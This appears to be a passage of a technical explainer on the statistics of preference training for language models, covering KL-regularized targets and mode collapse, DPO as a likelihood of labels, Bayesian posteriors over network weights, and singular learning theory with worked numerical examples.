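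*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen et al., 2026) shows that the target policy π* is often narrow, so even perfect training would often produce a narrow policy. Suppose the reference policy writes one correct solution 9% of the time and another 1% of the time. If both receive the same reward, π* keeps the ratio at nine to one for every β. If the rewards differ, a small β exaggerates the difference. At β = 0.1, a reward advantage of 0.5 multiplies the odds in favor of the higher-reward solution by 148.

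*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes the opposite, that a KL penalty prevents collapse, because π* gives some probability to every response the reference policy can produce. This is true, but that probability can be tiny. In the shop example at β = 0.1, it is about 1 in 70 million for the vague answer.

Experiments comparing the two directions of the KL penalty have had mixed results. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) reports that the usual penalty, KL(π||π_ref), led to a single style of solution, while the reversed penalty produced several. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) found that the usual direction worked better for math on a smaller Qwen3 model, probably because the reversed penalty kept the output more random than was useful. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* found little difference in experiments with 8-billion-parameter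 models that stayed close to the reference policy. Reversing the penalty also changes the target, so none of these comparisons can show whether a model's narrow output comes from a narrow target or from poor training.

GX-Chen and colleagues redesigned the objective so that its target covers all the high-reward responses. The redesign increased variety with either direction of the KL penalty, whereas neither direction did so without the redesign. The original target therefore accounts for at least part of the loss of variety.

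*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) finds that output variety keeps falling without a KL penalty, while adding one preserves some variety but lowers accuracy on the training problems. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the pressure toward less variety to maximizing average reward itself, and argues that a carefully tuned KL penalty can counteract this pressure but not remove it.

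### Staying close without a penalty

Training without a KL penalty can still keep a policy fairly close to its starting point. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on math, science questions and tool use, with either supervised fine-tuning or GRPO with a 0/1 reward and no KL penalty. They then tested the models on unrelated benchmarks. At equal performance on the new task, the GRPO models had forgotten much less.

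The best predictor of forgetting was KL(π_ref||π), measured on prompts from the new task. It explained 96% of the variation in a small image-classification experiment and 71% in the language models. In the image experiment, measures of how far the weights had moved explained only 34% to 58%.

Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the difference to learning from the policy's own responses. Of the four methods they compared on the science questions, the two that sampled from the current policy stayed closer to the starting model than the two that used fixed responses, whether or not the method also learned from wrong answers. Lambert instead attributes the difference to the mode-seeking divergence, under which training can shift probability towards one good way of doing the new task without changing the rest of the policy.

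Their theory connects this closeness to Bayes' rule. With a 0/1 reward, sampling from a policy and keeping only the right answers gives the always-right policy with the smallest KL divergence from the original policy. They prove that, under certain conditions, reinforcement learning converges to the closest always-right policy that the model can represent. If the model can represent any policy, the closest one is the reference policy conditioned on a right answer, which is also the limit of π* as β approaches zero. In this idealized case, the Bayesian description extends to training without a KL penalty.

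The proof requires that any mixture of two available policies also be available, which isn't generally true of neural networks. In the image experiment, the closest always-right distribution could be calculated directly. A network trained on its labels by supervised learning forgot less than the network trained by reinforcement learning, which suggests that reinforcement learning had not reached the ideal solution.

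### Measuring the distance to π*

Fan tested whether methods with the same theoretical target behave alike given the same budget. One experiment used cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones) to compare the directions in which the methods changed the last two layers of Qwen3-4B. When the sampling stayed anchored to the reference model, a PPO-style method and GRPO had a similarity of 1.000 in all three runs. Without the anchor, their similarity fell to 0.11–0.36. Reward-weighted fine-tuning should share their target, but its similarity to GRPO was only 0.11–0.20 even with the anchor.

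Another experiment compared accuracy on 256 math problems. The original model solved 83, GRPO 97, supervised fine-tuning 100, and a reward-weighted method 106. The 95% interval for the reward-weighted method's lead over the best standard method ran from −5.5 to +6.25 percentage points, so the results don't show which of the two is better. Each method was also trained only once.

Neither experiment measures the distance to π*. Two methods can move in the same direction and both fail to reach π*, and accuracy can be a misleading guide to how close they are. In the shop example at β = 1, a policy that always gives the complete answer has the highest average reward, but its KL divergence from π* is 0.99, compared with 0.28 for the untrained reference policy.

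These distances are easy to calculate because the example has only three responses. For a real model, they require Z(x), a sum over too many responses to compute exactly. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024) estimates Z(x) by extending many partial responses in parallel. Learned functions predict how well each one is likely to turn out, and the algorithm copies the promising ones and drops the others. On average, this gives a lower bound on log Z(x), and adding an exact sample from π* gives an upper bound.

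With both bounds, Zhao and colleagues can estimate the divergence between a trained policy and π* in either direction. They propose using KL(π*||π_w) to check whether PPO has dropped some of the good responses. This direction is useful because samples from π* include the dropped responses, which the policy itself rarely produces.

Getting exact samples from π* is difficult. Filtering drafts from the reference policy, as in the shop example, works when good responses are fairly common. But if β is small and the reference policy solves a problem once in a million attempts, a single sample takes about a million drafts.

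## In what sense is the DPO loss a likelihood?

People record which of two responses they prefer. These labels are data in the ordinary statistical sense, unlike the "optimality" of a response, which nobody observes. Reward-model training and DPO both fit the labels by maximum likelihood.

### Fitting a reward model

Let r_w be a network with parameters w that computes the reward in the Bradley–Terry model, and let the data contain n pairs, with y⁺ the preferred response in each and y⁻ the rejected one. If the labels are independent of one another given the pairs, the probability of all n labels is the product

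Π σ(r_w(x,y⁺) − r_w(x,y⁻)).

The maximum likelihood estimate is the w that makes this product largest. Taking the logarithm, changing the sign and dividing by n turns the product into an average of −log σ(r_w(x,y⁺) − r_w(x,y⁻)), which is the usual training loss for reward models. It is also the loss used in logistic regression, the standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes. The match would be exact if r_w were a weighted sum of features of the response, with the difference between the two responses' features as the input.

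Suppose 100 labelers compare the shop chatbot's complete answer with its vague one, and 88 prefer the complete answer. The likelihood of a reward gap g is σ(g)^88 · (1 − σ(g))^12. It peaks where σ(g) = 0.88, at g = log(88/12), or about 2. A larger gap would make the 88 labels more probable, but it would reduce the probability of the other 12 by a larger factor, so the product would fall.

### Putting the policy in place of the reward

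Rafailov and colleagues start from the formula for the optimal policy, π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x). Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x,y) = β log(π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

The last term is out of reach in practice, but the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and β log Z(x) cancels:

r(x,y) − r(x,y′) = β log(π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) − β log(π*(y′|x) / π_ref(y′|x)).

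DPO puts the network's policy π_w in place of π*. The quantity β log(π_w(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) is the implicit reward of the response, and the DPO loss is the reward-model loss with implicit rewards in it:

L(w) = −(1/n) Σ log σ(β log(π_w(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x)) − β log(π_w(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x))).

In the shop example at β = 1, the optimal policy raises the probability of the complete answer from 0.10 to 0.37 and lowers that of the vague one from 0.70 to 0.35. The implicit rewards are log(0.37/0.10) = 1.31 and log(0.35/0.70) = −0.69. The gap is 2, as in the original rewards, so the policy implies that a labeler prefers the complete answer to the vague one with probability σ(2), or about 0.88. The calculation doesn't involve Z or the probability of the third answer.

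Throughout training, π_w is the exact optimum for its own implicit reward, so replacing π* with a half-trained π_w is not an approximation. The labels determine what that reward should be.

Training starts with π_w equal to π_ref, where every implicit reward is zero and every label has probability 0.5. For each pair, a gradient step raises log π_w(y⁺|x) and lowers log π_w(y⁻|x), with a weight of β times the probability that the current policy gives to the opposite label. When the gap in the example reaches 2, that probability has fallen from 0.5 to 0.12 for a label that favors the complete answer and risen to 0.88 for one that favors the vague answer. If 88% of labels favor the complete answer, the updates in the two directions balance (0.88 × 0.12 against 0.12 × 0.88) and the gap stays at 2. Rafailov and colleagues found that the policy can degenerate without this weight.

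### A probability of labels, not of text

The DPO likelihood is the probability of the preference labels given the prompts, the response pairs and w, with π_ref and β held fixed. It doesn't include the probability of the responses, which can come from any source. Supervised fine-tuning also maximizes a likelihood, but there the data are the responses, and the likelihood of a response y to a prompt x is π_w(y|x).

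A policy can therefore fit the labels well while making the preferred text much less probable. *MaPPO* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about how long a printer takes to print 200 pages. Both answers are correct, and a reward model scores them at 0.95 and 0.91.

| | Log-probability of preferred answer | Log-probability of rejected answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
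| Before DPO | −14.3 | −43.4 | 29.1 |
| After DPO | −121.5 | −443.2 | 321.7 |

The preferred answer became less probable by a factor of more than 10^46. The loss depends only on the difference between the two answers' log-probabilities, which grew by 292.6. The resulting reward gap depends on β. With β = 0.01, the value Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) use in *Implicit Reward as the Bridge*, it would be 2.9, which corresponds to a label probability of 95%. Lan and colleagues think the result violates the purpose of training, which is to make good responses more probable. That is a fair complaint about the method, but a likelihood of labels does not prevent good responses from becoming less probable. Lambert describes falling probabilities for both responses as one of DPO's core issues, and adds that the practical impact is not well known.

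### What the labels leave undetermined

Adding the same constant to every reward for a prompt leaves the label probabilities unchanged, so no amount of preference data can determine that constant. In statistical terms, it is not identifiable. Developers of reward models often fix it by convention, such as by setting the average reward to zero.

DPO settles it automatically. Rafailov and colleagues group reward functions into classes whose members differ only by such a shift, and prove that, under mild assumptions, each class contains one reward of the form β log(π/π_ref). This is the reward for which Z(x) = 1, because a policy's probabilities add up to 1. In the shop example, Z is 1.98 and its logarithm is 0.68. Subtracting 0.68 from the rewards gives −0.68, 0.32 and 1.32, which are the implicit rewards of the optimal policy. All members of a class have the same optimal policy, so the subtraction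 does not change it.

Normalization removes only the shift. Suppose the data compare the vague answer with the complete one but never include the merely correct one. These two policies then give every label the same probability:

| Policy | Vague | Correct | Complete | Gap between complete and vague |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal policy at β = 1 | 0.353 | 0.274 | 0.373 | 2 |
| Alternative | 0.035 | 0.927 | 0.037 | 2 |

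The labels determine only the ratio between the probabilities of the two compared answers, so both can lose nearly all their probability to a third answer, much as in the printer example. Comparing the correct answer with either of the others would rule out the alternative.

The choice of pairs also affects how quickly the estimate improves. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) proves that, with enough data, the shortfall of the DPO policy is at most of order 1/n times a factor that depends on the curvature of the loss around the true parameters for the chosen pairs. In the proof, the estimate settles close to one true parameter setting. In a neural network, however, many settings of w can produce the same policy. For example, swapping two interchangeable units changes w but not the policy. Preference labels can't distinguish those settings, even if the policy is normalized.

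### Adding a prior over the parameters

A likelihood becomes a posterior once there is a prior. With a prior p(w) over parameter settings, Bayes' rule gives

p(w | labels) ∝ p(w) · Π σ(β log(π_w(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x)) − β log(π_w(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x))).

This is a posterior over parameters in the full sense, since the labels are observations and the Bradley–Terry model assigns them probabilities that add up to 1. (Whether people really choose in that way is a separate matter.)

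Suppose w has only two possible settings. One produces the reference policy, under which each label has probability 0.5. The other produces the optimal policy at β = 1, under which a labeler prefers the complete answer with probability 0.88. Each setting has a prior probability of 0.5. After three labels in favor of the complete answer, the likelihoods are 0.5³ = 0.125 and 0.88³ ≈ 0.68, so the second setting has a posterior probability of about 85%. Averaging over the posterior gives a probability of about 82% that the next labeler prefers the complete answer.

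This example contains both kinds of posterior. The 85% is the posterior probability of a whole network. That network's distribution over the three answers (0.35, 0.27 and 0.37) is a posterior over responses, and it would be the same if the network's posterior probability were 10%.

Ordinary DPO would return the second setting. It searches for the single w with the lowest loss and doesn't record how much better that w is than the alternatives. Adding weight decay, a penalty on large weights, amounts to using a Gaussian prior, but the result is still a single network, at the peak of the posterior (the maximum a posteriori, or MAP, estimate).

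In DPO, the reference policy is part of the formula that converts a policy into label probabilities. A prior over w would be a further choice, which ordinary DPO leaves out. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* (2025) describes the DPO loss as the negative log of a posterior over policies, with a prior proportional to exp(−β KL(π||π_ref)). But the label likelihood it uses already accounts for the entire DPO loss, and the prior would add a KL term that the loss doesn't contain. On a prompt without labels, such a prior would favor the reference policy, whereas the DPO loss doesn't depend on what the policy does there. A prior also loses influence as data accumulate, while π_ref does not. Even with unlimited labels on every pair, the best policy is still π_ref · exp(r/β)/Z.

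MaPPO, the method of Lan and colleagues, has "maximum a posteriori" in its name and raises a similar doubt. It multiplies the implicit reward of the rejected response by the gap between the two responses' scores from a reward model, a number between 0 and 1. When the scores are close, as in the printer example, training pushes the rejected response down less. Lan and colleagues derive this by multiplying the likelihood of each pair by a "prior" factor. But a prior over w doesn't depend on which response the labeler chose, and its weight doesn't grow with the data. The MaPPO factor does depend on the labeler's choice, and because there is one for every pair, the factors together gain weight as the data grow. The method still works well. With Mistral-7B-Instruct, its win rate on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark was 30.56%, against 18.24% for DPO. However, it outputs one network, and its loss is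 better understood as a reweighted DPO loss than as the log of a posterior.

### Which variants keep the likelihood

McAlinn and Takanashi's test for Gibbs posteriors is a quick way to sort the many variants of DPO. Here it requires exp(−loss) to sum to a constant over the two possible labels. In the table below, z is the implicit reward of the preferred response minus that of the other response, so reversing the label changes z to −z. The formulas follow the survey by Raheja and Pochhi, except for the IPO target, which is given in its more common form, 1/2 at β = 1.

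| Method | Loss for one pair | Total at z = 0 | Total at z = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −log σ(z) | 1 | 1 |
| SimPO with a margin of 1 | −log σ(z − 1) | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| SLiC-HF | max(0, 1 − z) | 0.74 | 1.05 |
| IPO | (z − 1/2)² | 1.56 | 0.11 |

SimPO (Simple Preference Optimization) has no reference policy. Its implicit reward is β times the log-probability of the response divided by its length. Without its margin, SimPO would pass the test, and Raheja and Pochhi list it under the Bradley–Terry model. But the loss subtracts the margin from the preferred response's lead, whichever response is preferred, so when the two rewards are equal, each label gets a probability of only 0.27. The remaining 0.46 could go to a third label, "tie", but the data would then have to include ties. SLiC-HF, an earlier method, stops increasing the preferred response's lead once it reaches 1, and the total over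 its two labels isn't constant either.

IPO (Identity Preference Optimization) deliberately gives up the likelihood. According to *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), it was designed to avoid the Bradley–Terry assumption, which its derivation doesn't use. The squared loss pulls every preferred response towards the same lead over the rejected one. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) points out that this strengthens the training signal for close pairs and weakens it for lopsided ones. One could call the loss a Gaussian log-likelihood for a numerical measurement that always happens to equal 1/2 or −1/2, but it isn't a likelihood for labels with only two possible values.

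IPO still targets a reward-tilted policy. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) identifies the reward as the average probability that a response beats one from the reference policy. If the Bradley–Terry model holds in the shop example, these rewards are 0.42 for the vague answer, 0.64 for the correct one and 0.81 for the complete one. At β = 1 the resulting policy gives the complete answer 14% of the time, compared with 37% under DPO. So IPO has a posterior over responses but no likelihood for labels, and the two Bayesian descriptions of preference training don't depend on each other.

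KTO (Kahneman–Tversky Optimization) trains on single responses marked good or bad. *Relative Preference Optimization* (2024) notes that KTO maximizes a measure of utility instead of the likelihood of preferences. ORPO (Odds Ratio Preference Optimization) combines a likelihood term for the text of the preferred response with a preference term that compares the odds of the two responses. For any of these losses, a prior multiplied by exp(−loss) still defines a Gibbs posterior over w, provided its integral over w is finite. However, the data no longer determine how strongly to weigh the loss against the prior.

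Rankings, in contrast, have a proper likelihood. The Plackett–Luce model treats a ranking as a series of choices, first of the best response, then of the best of those that remain, and so on. In each choice, the probability of picking a response is proportional to exp(r). Z(x) cancels within each choice, so DPO extends to rankings directly. In the shop example, the probability of ranking the complete response first, the correct one second and the vague one last is 0.67 × 0.73 = 0.49. Splitting a ranking into pairs, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, is less exact, because the 36 pairs from a ranking of nine responses are not independent labels. Treating them as independent may do little harm to a point estimate, but it will make the posterior too narrow.

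### Approximating the posterior

When a model has few parameters, a computer can sample from the posterior directly. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) ranks language models by estimating a strength for each one. It puts a Gaussian prior on the strengths and uses a Bradley–Terry likelihood for which of two models solves a problem when only one of them does. The Metropolis–Hastings algorithm then proposes random changes to the strengths and accepts or rejects each change so that, over many steps, it samples strengths in proportion to their posterior probability.

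Computing the exact posterior is infeasible for large networks, and even a Gaussian approximation is too big. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) explains that the number of entries in the covariance matrix is the square of the number of parameters, so a modest network of a million parameters needs a trillion entries. Zhou and Biyik restrict the posterior to a small subspace of the parameters and update it after each label. On simulated control tasks, their method needed no more labels than four other Bayesian methods to reach the same reward model quality, and it ran much faster.

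For language models, the usual way to approximate the posterior over weights is the Laplace approximation. It trains the network as usual, measures how sharply the loss curves around the trained weights, and fits a Gaussian that is wider in directions where the curvature is lower. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2024) applies it to LoRA weights, which are small trainable matrices added to a frozen network. The paper's 70-million-parameter reward model was trained on preferences from a 7-billion-parameter "gold" reward model, used in place of human judges. A third model generated 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. As the small reward model chose the best response from larger and larger sets, the gold score of its choices eventually fell, a sign that it was choosing responses it had overrated. Subtracting an uncertainty penalty from each reward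 considerably reduced this problem.

In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025) compute a posterior over only the last layer, about 512 of the roughly 6 million parameters they train. They use this posterior to choose which responses to compare next, and another reward model labels the comparisons.

| Training pairs | Runs | Accuracy with random pairs | Best accuracy with chosen pairs |
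|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 | 3 | 56.1% | 59.7% |
| 3,500 | 1 | 54.9% | 63.5% |

Every setting tested beat random pairs. However, the best result with 3,500 pairs came from the setting that selects strong rivals without accounting for how uncertain the comparison is, so the gain is weak evidence that the posterior is accurate.

A Laplace approximation also assumes that the loss rises in every direction from the trained network. When many settings of w give the same predictions, the loss is flat in some directions and its curvature in them is zero. Yang and colleagues add the precision of a Gaussian prior to the curvature. This keeps the calculation possible, but the prior alone determines the spread in those directions.

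Ensembles approximate the posterior without assuming it is Gaussian. *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (2024) trains several reward heads on top of one frozen network and treats a randomly chosen head as a draw from the posterior. *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* (2025) randomly reweights the data, finds the parameters that minimize the reweighted loss, and treats each solution as an approximate sample.

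*POETS* (Menet, Krause and Rahimi, 2026) is the nearest thing to a Bayesian DPO for large models, and it starts from the same inversion of the reward formula. It trains an ensemble of policies, each with its own random weighting of the data, and treats disagreement between their implicit rewards as uncertainty. The policies share nearly all their weights and differ only in small additions to the final layer, so 16 of them take just 7.7% more time and 16.8% more memory than one. But POETS fits implicit rewards to numerical scores rather than preference labels, using squared error, and the ensemble varies only a small part of w.

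*Patterning in Practice* (2026) samples the weights of a reward model built on Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google with 9 billion parameters. With L_n for the average loss, w* for the trained weights and t for the inverse temperature, which sets how much the data count, the target distribution is proportional to

exp(−n · t · L_n(w) − (c/2) · ||w − w*||²).

The sampler follows the gradient of the loss with random noise added at each step. If L_n is the Bradley–Terry loss and t = 1, the first term is exactly the log-likelihood of the labels. The second term, with strength c, keeps the samples near w*. It has the form of a Gaussian prior, but its center comes from training on data, so the distribution describes the neighborhood of one trained network rather than what someone should believe about w after seeing the labels. Singular learning theory motivates studying such neighborhoods.

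## What does singular learning theory prove, and under what conditions?

Sumio Watanabe and his collaborators developed singular learning theory, which describes the posterior over parameters without the Laplace approximation's assumption that the loss rises in every direction from its minimum.

### Why neural networks are singular

A model is regular if different parameters give different distributions and its Fisher information matrix is positive definite everywhere. This matrix measures how strongly the model's predictions respond to a small move in each direction of parameter space. A model that is not regular is singular, under the definition used in *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023).

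Neural networks fail both requirements. Many use ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs and output zero for negative ones. Doubling a unit's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones leaves the network's output unchanged. Daniel Murfet, a mathematician who applies the theory to deep learning, told Filan in *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* that symmetries like this one, which hold throughout parameter space, are fairly boring. He finds it more interesting that different solutions to the same problem leave different amounts of freedom in the weights. This freedom is large in practice. Watanabe (2024) writes in *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics* that the matrix of second derivatives of the loss (the Hessian) near a trained deep network generally has a rank far below the number of parameters.

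The smallest example has two weights, a and b, and outputs abx for an input x. Suppose the correct output is always zero, plus some noise. Let K be the excess loss, which is the expected loss minus its lowest possible value. With suitable units, K(a,b) = a²b². This is zero whenever a = 0 or b = 0, so the best parameters form a cross. For comparison, a regular model with two independent inputs, x₁ and x₂, outputs ax₁ + bx₂. Its excess loss is a² + b², which is zero only at the origin.

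For the regular model, the Bernstein–von Mises theorem shows that the posterior approaches a Gaussian as the number of data points n grows. The covariance of this Gaussian is the inverse of n times the Hessian, so its width shrinks like 1/√n in both directions. This formula doesn't work for a²b² because the Hessian has no inverse at points such as (0.5, 0), where the second derivative in the a direction is zero, or the origin, where all the second derivatives are zero. With more data, the posterior concentrates more tightly around the cross, but it never takes the elliptical shape of a Gaussian.

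### The learning coefficient

The theory replaces curvature with volume. Let V(ε) be the volume of parameters whose excess loss is at most ε. As ε shrinks to zero,

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log(1/ε))^(m−1),

where c is a constant, λ is the learning coefficient and m is a whole number called the multiplicity. In a regular model with d parameters, the near-optimal region is an ellipsoid whose radii are proportional to √ε. Its volume is proportional to ε^(d/2), so λ = d/2 and m = 1.

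For a² + b² the region is a disc of radius √ε and area πε, which gives λ = 1. For a²b², let a and b range from −1 to 1. The excess loss is at most ε when |ab| ≤ √ε. In the quarter where both weights are positive, b can take any value up to 1 if a is below √ε, and any value up to √ε/a otherwise. The area of that quarter is

√ε + ∫ (√ε/a) da = √ε · (1 + ½ log(1/ε)),

with the integral running from √ε to 1. The four quarters together have area 4√ε · (1 + ½ log(1/ε)). The power of ε is 1/2 and there is one factor of log(1/ε), so λ = 1/2 and m = 2.

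| Allowed excess loss ε | Share of the square, a² + b² | Share of the square, a²b² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.79% | 33% |
| 0.0001 | 0.0079% | 5.6% |
| 0.000001 | 0.000079% | 0.79% |

In the last row, the singular model has about 10,000 times as many near-optimal parameters as the regular one. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, interpret λ as the number of extra bits needed to specify a parameter setting when the allowed excess loss, already small, is halved. That is one bit for a² + b² and about half a bit for a²b².

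The logarithm comes from the crossing point, where the near-optimal strips around the two lines meet. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) gives the example K = (a + b)², where the best parameters form a single line. Here λ is also 1/2, but m = 1.

In simple cases, λ is half the number of directions that the data constrain. In Murfet's example, a model with ten parameters whose loss is a sum of eight squares has λ = 4. However, a direction in which the loss rises as the fourth power contributes only 1/4 instead of 1/2, so λ also depends on how firmly the data constrain each direction.

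*Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics* (Watanabe, 2022) lists rules for combining known values of the coefficient λ. For two functions of separate parameters, the coefficient of their sum is the sum of their coefficients, and the coefficient of their product is the smaller of the two. For example, a² and b² each have λ = 1/2, so a² + b² has λ = 1 and a²b² has λ = 1/2.

For a general loss, the theory relies on Heisuke Hironaka's 1964 theorem, which guarantees a change of coordinates that turns K, locally, into a product of powers. For K = a² + b², setting a = u and b = uv gives K = u²(1 + v²). The factor 1 + v² is never zero, so only u² affects λ. This change also multiplies areas by |u|. When K behaves like u^(2k) and areas are multiplied by |u|^h, λ = (h + 1)/(2k). Here k and h are both 1, so λ = 1 again. With several coordinates, λ is the smallest such ratio, and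 m is the largest number of coordinates that share it at one point. This calculation is infeasible for a large network.

The learning coefficient λ depends on the truth as well as on the model. Lau and colleagues give the example of a model with one weight w between 0 and 1 that outputs w⁸f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)f₂(x), where f₁ is a simple function and f₂ is a random lookup table. λ is 1/2 if f₁ is the truth but only 1/16 if f₂ is, because w⁸ stays tiny over a wide range of w near zero. The lookup table is therefore the simpler solution as measured by λ. A low λ means that a solution takes up a lot of the model's parameter space, and such a solution need not be simple in any other sense.

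The prior can also affect λ. If the prior is positive at the best parameters, λ is at most d/2. Jeffreys' prior, a standard choice in statistics, is zero at singularities, and Watanabe notes that λ is then at least d/2.

A large network has many separate solutions, so Lau and colleagues define a local learning coefficient (LLC). They apply the same volume law inside a small ball around one parameter setting w*, provided no setting in the ball has a lower loss than w*.

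### The free energy formula

The posterior gives each parameter setting a weight of exp(−n·L_n(w)) times its prior density, where L_n is the average loss on n data points. The free energy F_n of a region is minus the logarithm of the total weight in it. Watanabe's central result is that, for a region around a solution w*,

F_n = n·L_n(w*) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + terms that stay bounded.

The formula can be derived roughly as follows. Settings whose excess loss is well below 1/n have nearly the same weight as w*, while settings far above 1/n have almost none. The total weight is therefore about exp(−n·L_n(w*)) times V(1/n), the volume of settings whose loss is within 1/n of the best. By the volume law, V(1/n) is proportional to n^(−λ) · (log n)^(m−1), and taking minus the logarithm of the total weight gives the formula. The hard part of the proof is controlling the random difference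 between the loss on the data and the expected loss.

The first term measures fit and grows in proportion to n. The second is larger for solutions that take up less volume. In a regular model it equals (d/2) log n, so each parameter adds half a log n (*Math for AI safety*, 2026). In a singular model it can be much smaller. With a million data points, log n is 13.8. If two solutions fit equally well and have coefficients of 1 and 1/2, the second term differs by 6.9, which gives the solution with the lower coefficient 1,000 times the posterior weight of the other. If that solution also has a multiplicity of 2 and the other a multiplicity of 1, the third term multiplies this ratio by about 14. The bounded terms include the effect of the prior.

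### A switch between two solutions

Since n grows faster than log n, fit eventually outweighs volume. Before that, the posterior can favor a solution that fits worse. Suppose a simple solution has an average loss that is higher by δL, and an accurate solution has a learning coefficient that is higher by δλ. Ignoring the smaller terms, the free energy of the simple solution minus that of the accurate one is

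n·δL − δλ·log n.

The posterior favors the simple solution while this is negative and the accurate one once it is positive. The switch comes at the sample size n* where the two terms are equal:

n*/log n* = δλ/δL.

With δλ = 2 and δL = 0.01, the right-hand side is 200, and n* is about 1,460. (The equation has another solution just above n = 1, where a formula for large n means nothing.)

| Data points | n·δL | δλ·log n | Posterior odds |
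|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0 | 9.2 | 3,700 to 1 for the simple solution |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 13.8 | 45 to 1 for the simple solution |
| 1,460 | 14.6 | 14.6 | Even |
| 2,000 | 20.0 | 15.2 | 120 to 1 for the accurate solution |
| 3,000 | 30.0 | 16.0 | 1.2 million to 1 for the accurate solution |

The odds change so quickly because they are the exponential of the difference in free energy. Researchers call such a switch a Bayesian phase transition. A regular model has only one best region, and the posterior narrows around it.

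In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026), Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues extend the theory to reinforcement learning and derive the same condition with regret in place of loss. They caution that the condition ignores the smaller terms, and that a different prior could delay the switch or remove it. In the example above, a prior that favors the simple solution by an extra factor of 20 moves the switch to about 1,800 data points. If the prior favors the accurate solution by a factor of more than about 5,400, that solution has the higher posterior probability from the start and there is no switch.

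When the switch happens also depends on chance, because δL is a difference in loss on the actual data. If the accurate solution is the truth, n·δL typically varies by about 5 between datasets at n = 1,460, which can move the switch by several hundred data points. So the formula is better at predicting that a switch will happen than when. Murfet similarly points out that the unknown smaller terms could in principle prevent transitions even in toy systems. He considers the match between theory and Bayesian transitions in toy models quite solid, and its relevance to very large models an open question.

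### Prediction error

A Bayesian prediction averages over the posterior, and its excess error is its KL divergence from the true distribution. If the model contains the true distribution, the expected excess error is about λ/n.

This follows from the free energy formula. Watanabe shows that the expected error on the next data point equals the expected increase in free energy from adding that point, apart from a constant that depends only on the noise in the data. The λ log n term grows by λ log(n + 1) − λ log n, or about λ/n.

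A regular model with d parameters and n data points has an excess error of d/(2n), which is 0.05 for 1,000 parameters and 10,000 data points. A singular model with the same d and n but λ = 50 would have an excess error of 0.005. Adding parameters always raises a regular model's excess error at a given n, but it can leave a singular model's λ almost unchanged. Pepin Lehalleur (2024), in *Singular learning theory*, considers this important because very large networks often generalize well.

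The result concerns an average over the whole posterior, but developers use a single network found by gradient descent. *Math for AI safety* calls it a central open question whether the theory also predicts which solutions gradient descent selects.

### What a problem must supply

The theorems need more than a distribution with the form of a posterior. The table gives the main ingredients.

| Ingredient | What goes wrong without it |
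|---|---|
| Parameters w with a prior that is positive around the best settings | There is no volume of parameters to measure, or the prior rules out the solution |
| A loss that is analytic in w | The volume may not follow a power law, so λ may not exist |
| A sample size n that multiplies the loss | There is nothing to grow, and the formula describes only large n |
| A lowest loss that some w in a compact (closed and bounded) set attains | The posterior may drift towards infinity instead of settling |
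| A model that contains the truth, or else relatively finite variance | Random variation in the data can swamp the λ log n term |

A function is analytic if, near every point, it equals a convergent power series. The function exp(−1/w²), set to zero at w = 0, is smooth but not analytic there. As an excess loss, it is so flat near zero that the volume of parameters with loss below ε shrinks like 1/√log(1/ε), which is slower than any positive power of ε. Networks with smooth activation functions such as tanh are analytic, but ReLU networks are not, because ReLU has a kink at zero. Pepin Lehalleur describes the usual practice as pretending that everything is close enough to analytic, which seems to work well in experiments.

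In the standard theory, the data points are also independent draws from one fixed distribution. The loss is minus the average log-likelihood, and every parameter setting must allow every outcome that can occur. Some parameter setting must also attain the lowest loss. This condition fails if a coin always lands heads and the model gives heads a probability of σ(w), because raising w always lowers the loss. Capping w creates a best value, but only at the cap.

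Relatively finite variance is the least intuitive condition. Let w₀ be a best setting, and compare the probabilities that w₀ and another setting w give to a single data point. The logarithm of their ratio shows how much better w₀ did on that point. Its average is the excess loss K(w). The condition requires a constant C such that, for every w,

average of (log-ratio)² ≤ C · K(w).

This condition means that a setting that does almost as well as the best one on average must also do almost as well on nearly every data point, without large gains and losses that cancel. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) points out that all the best settings must therefore make the same predictions, because K is zero at any other best setting, so the log-ratio must be zero there too.

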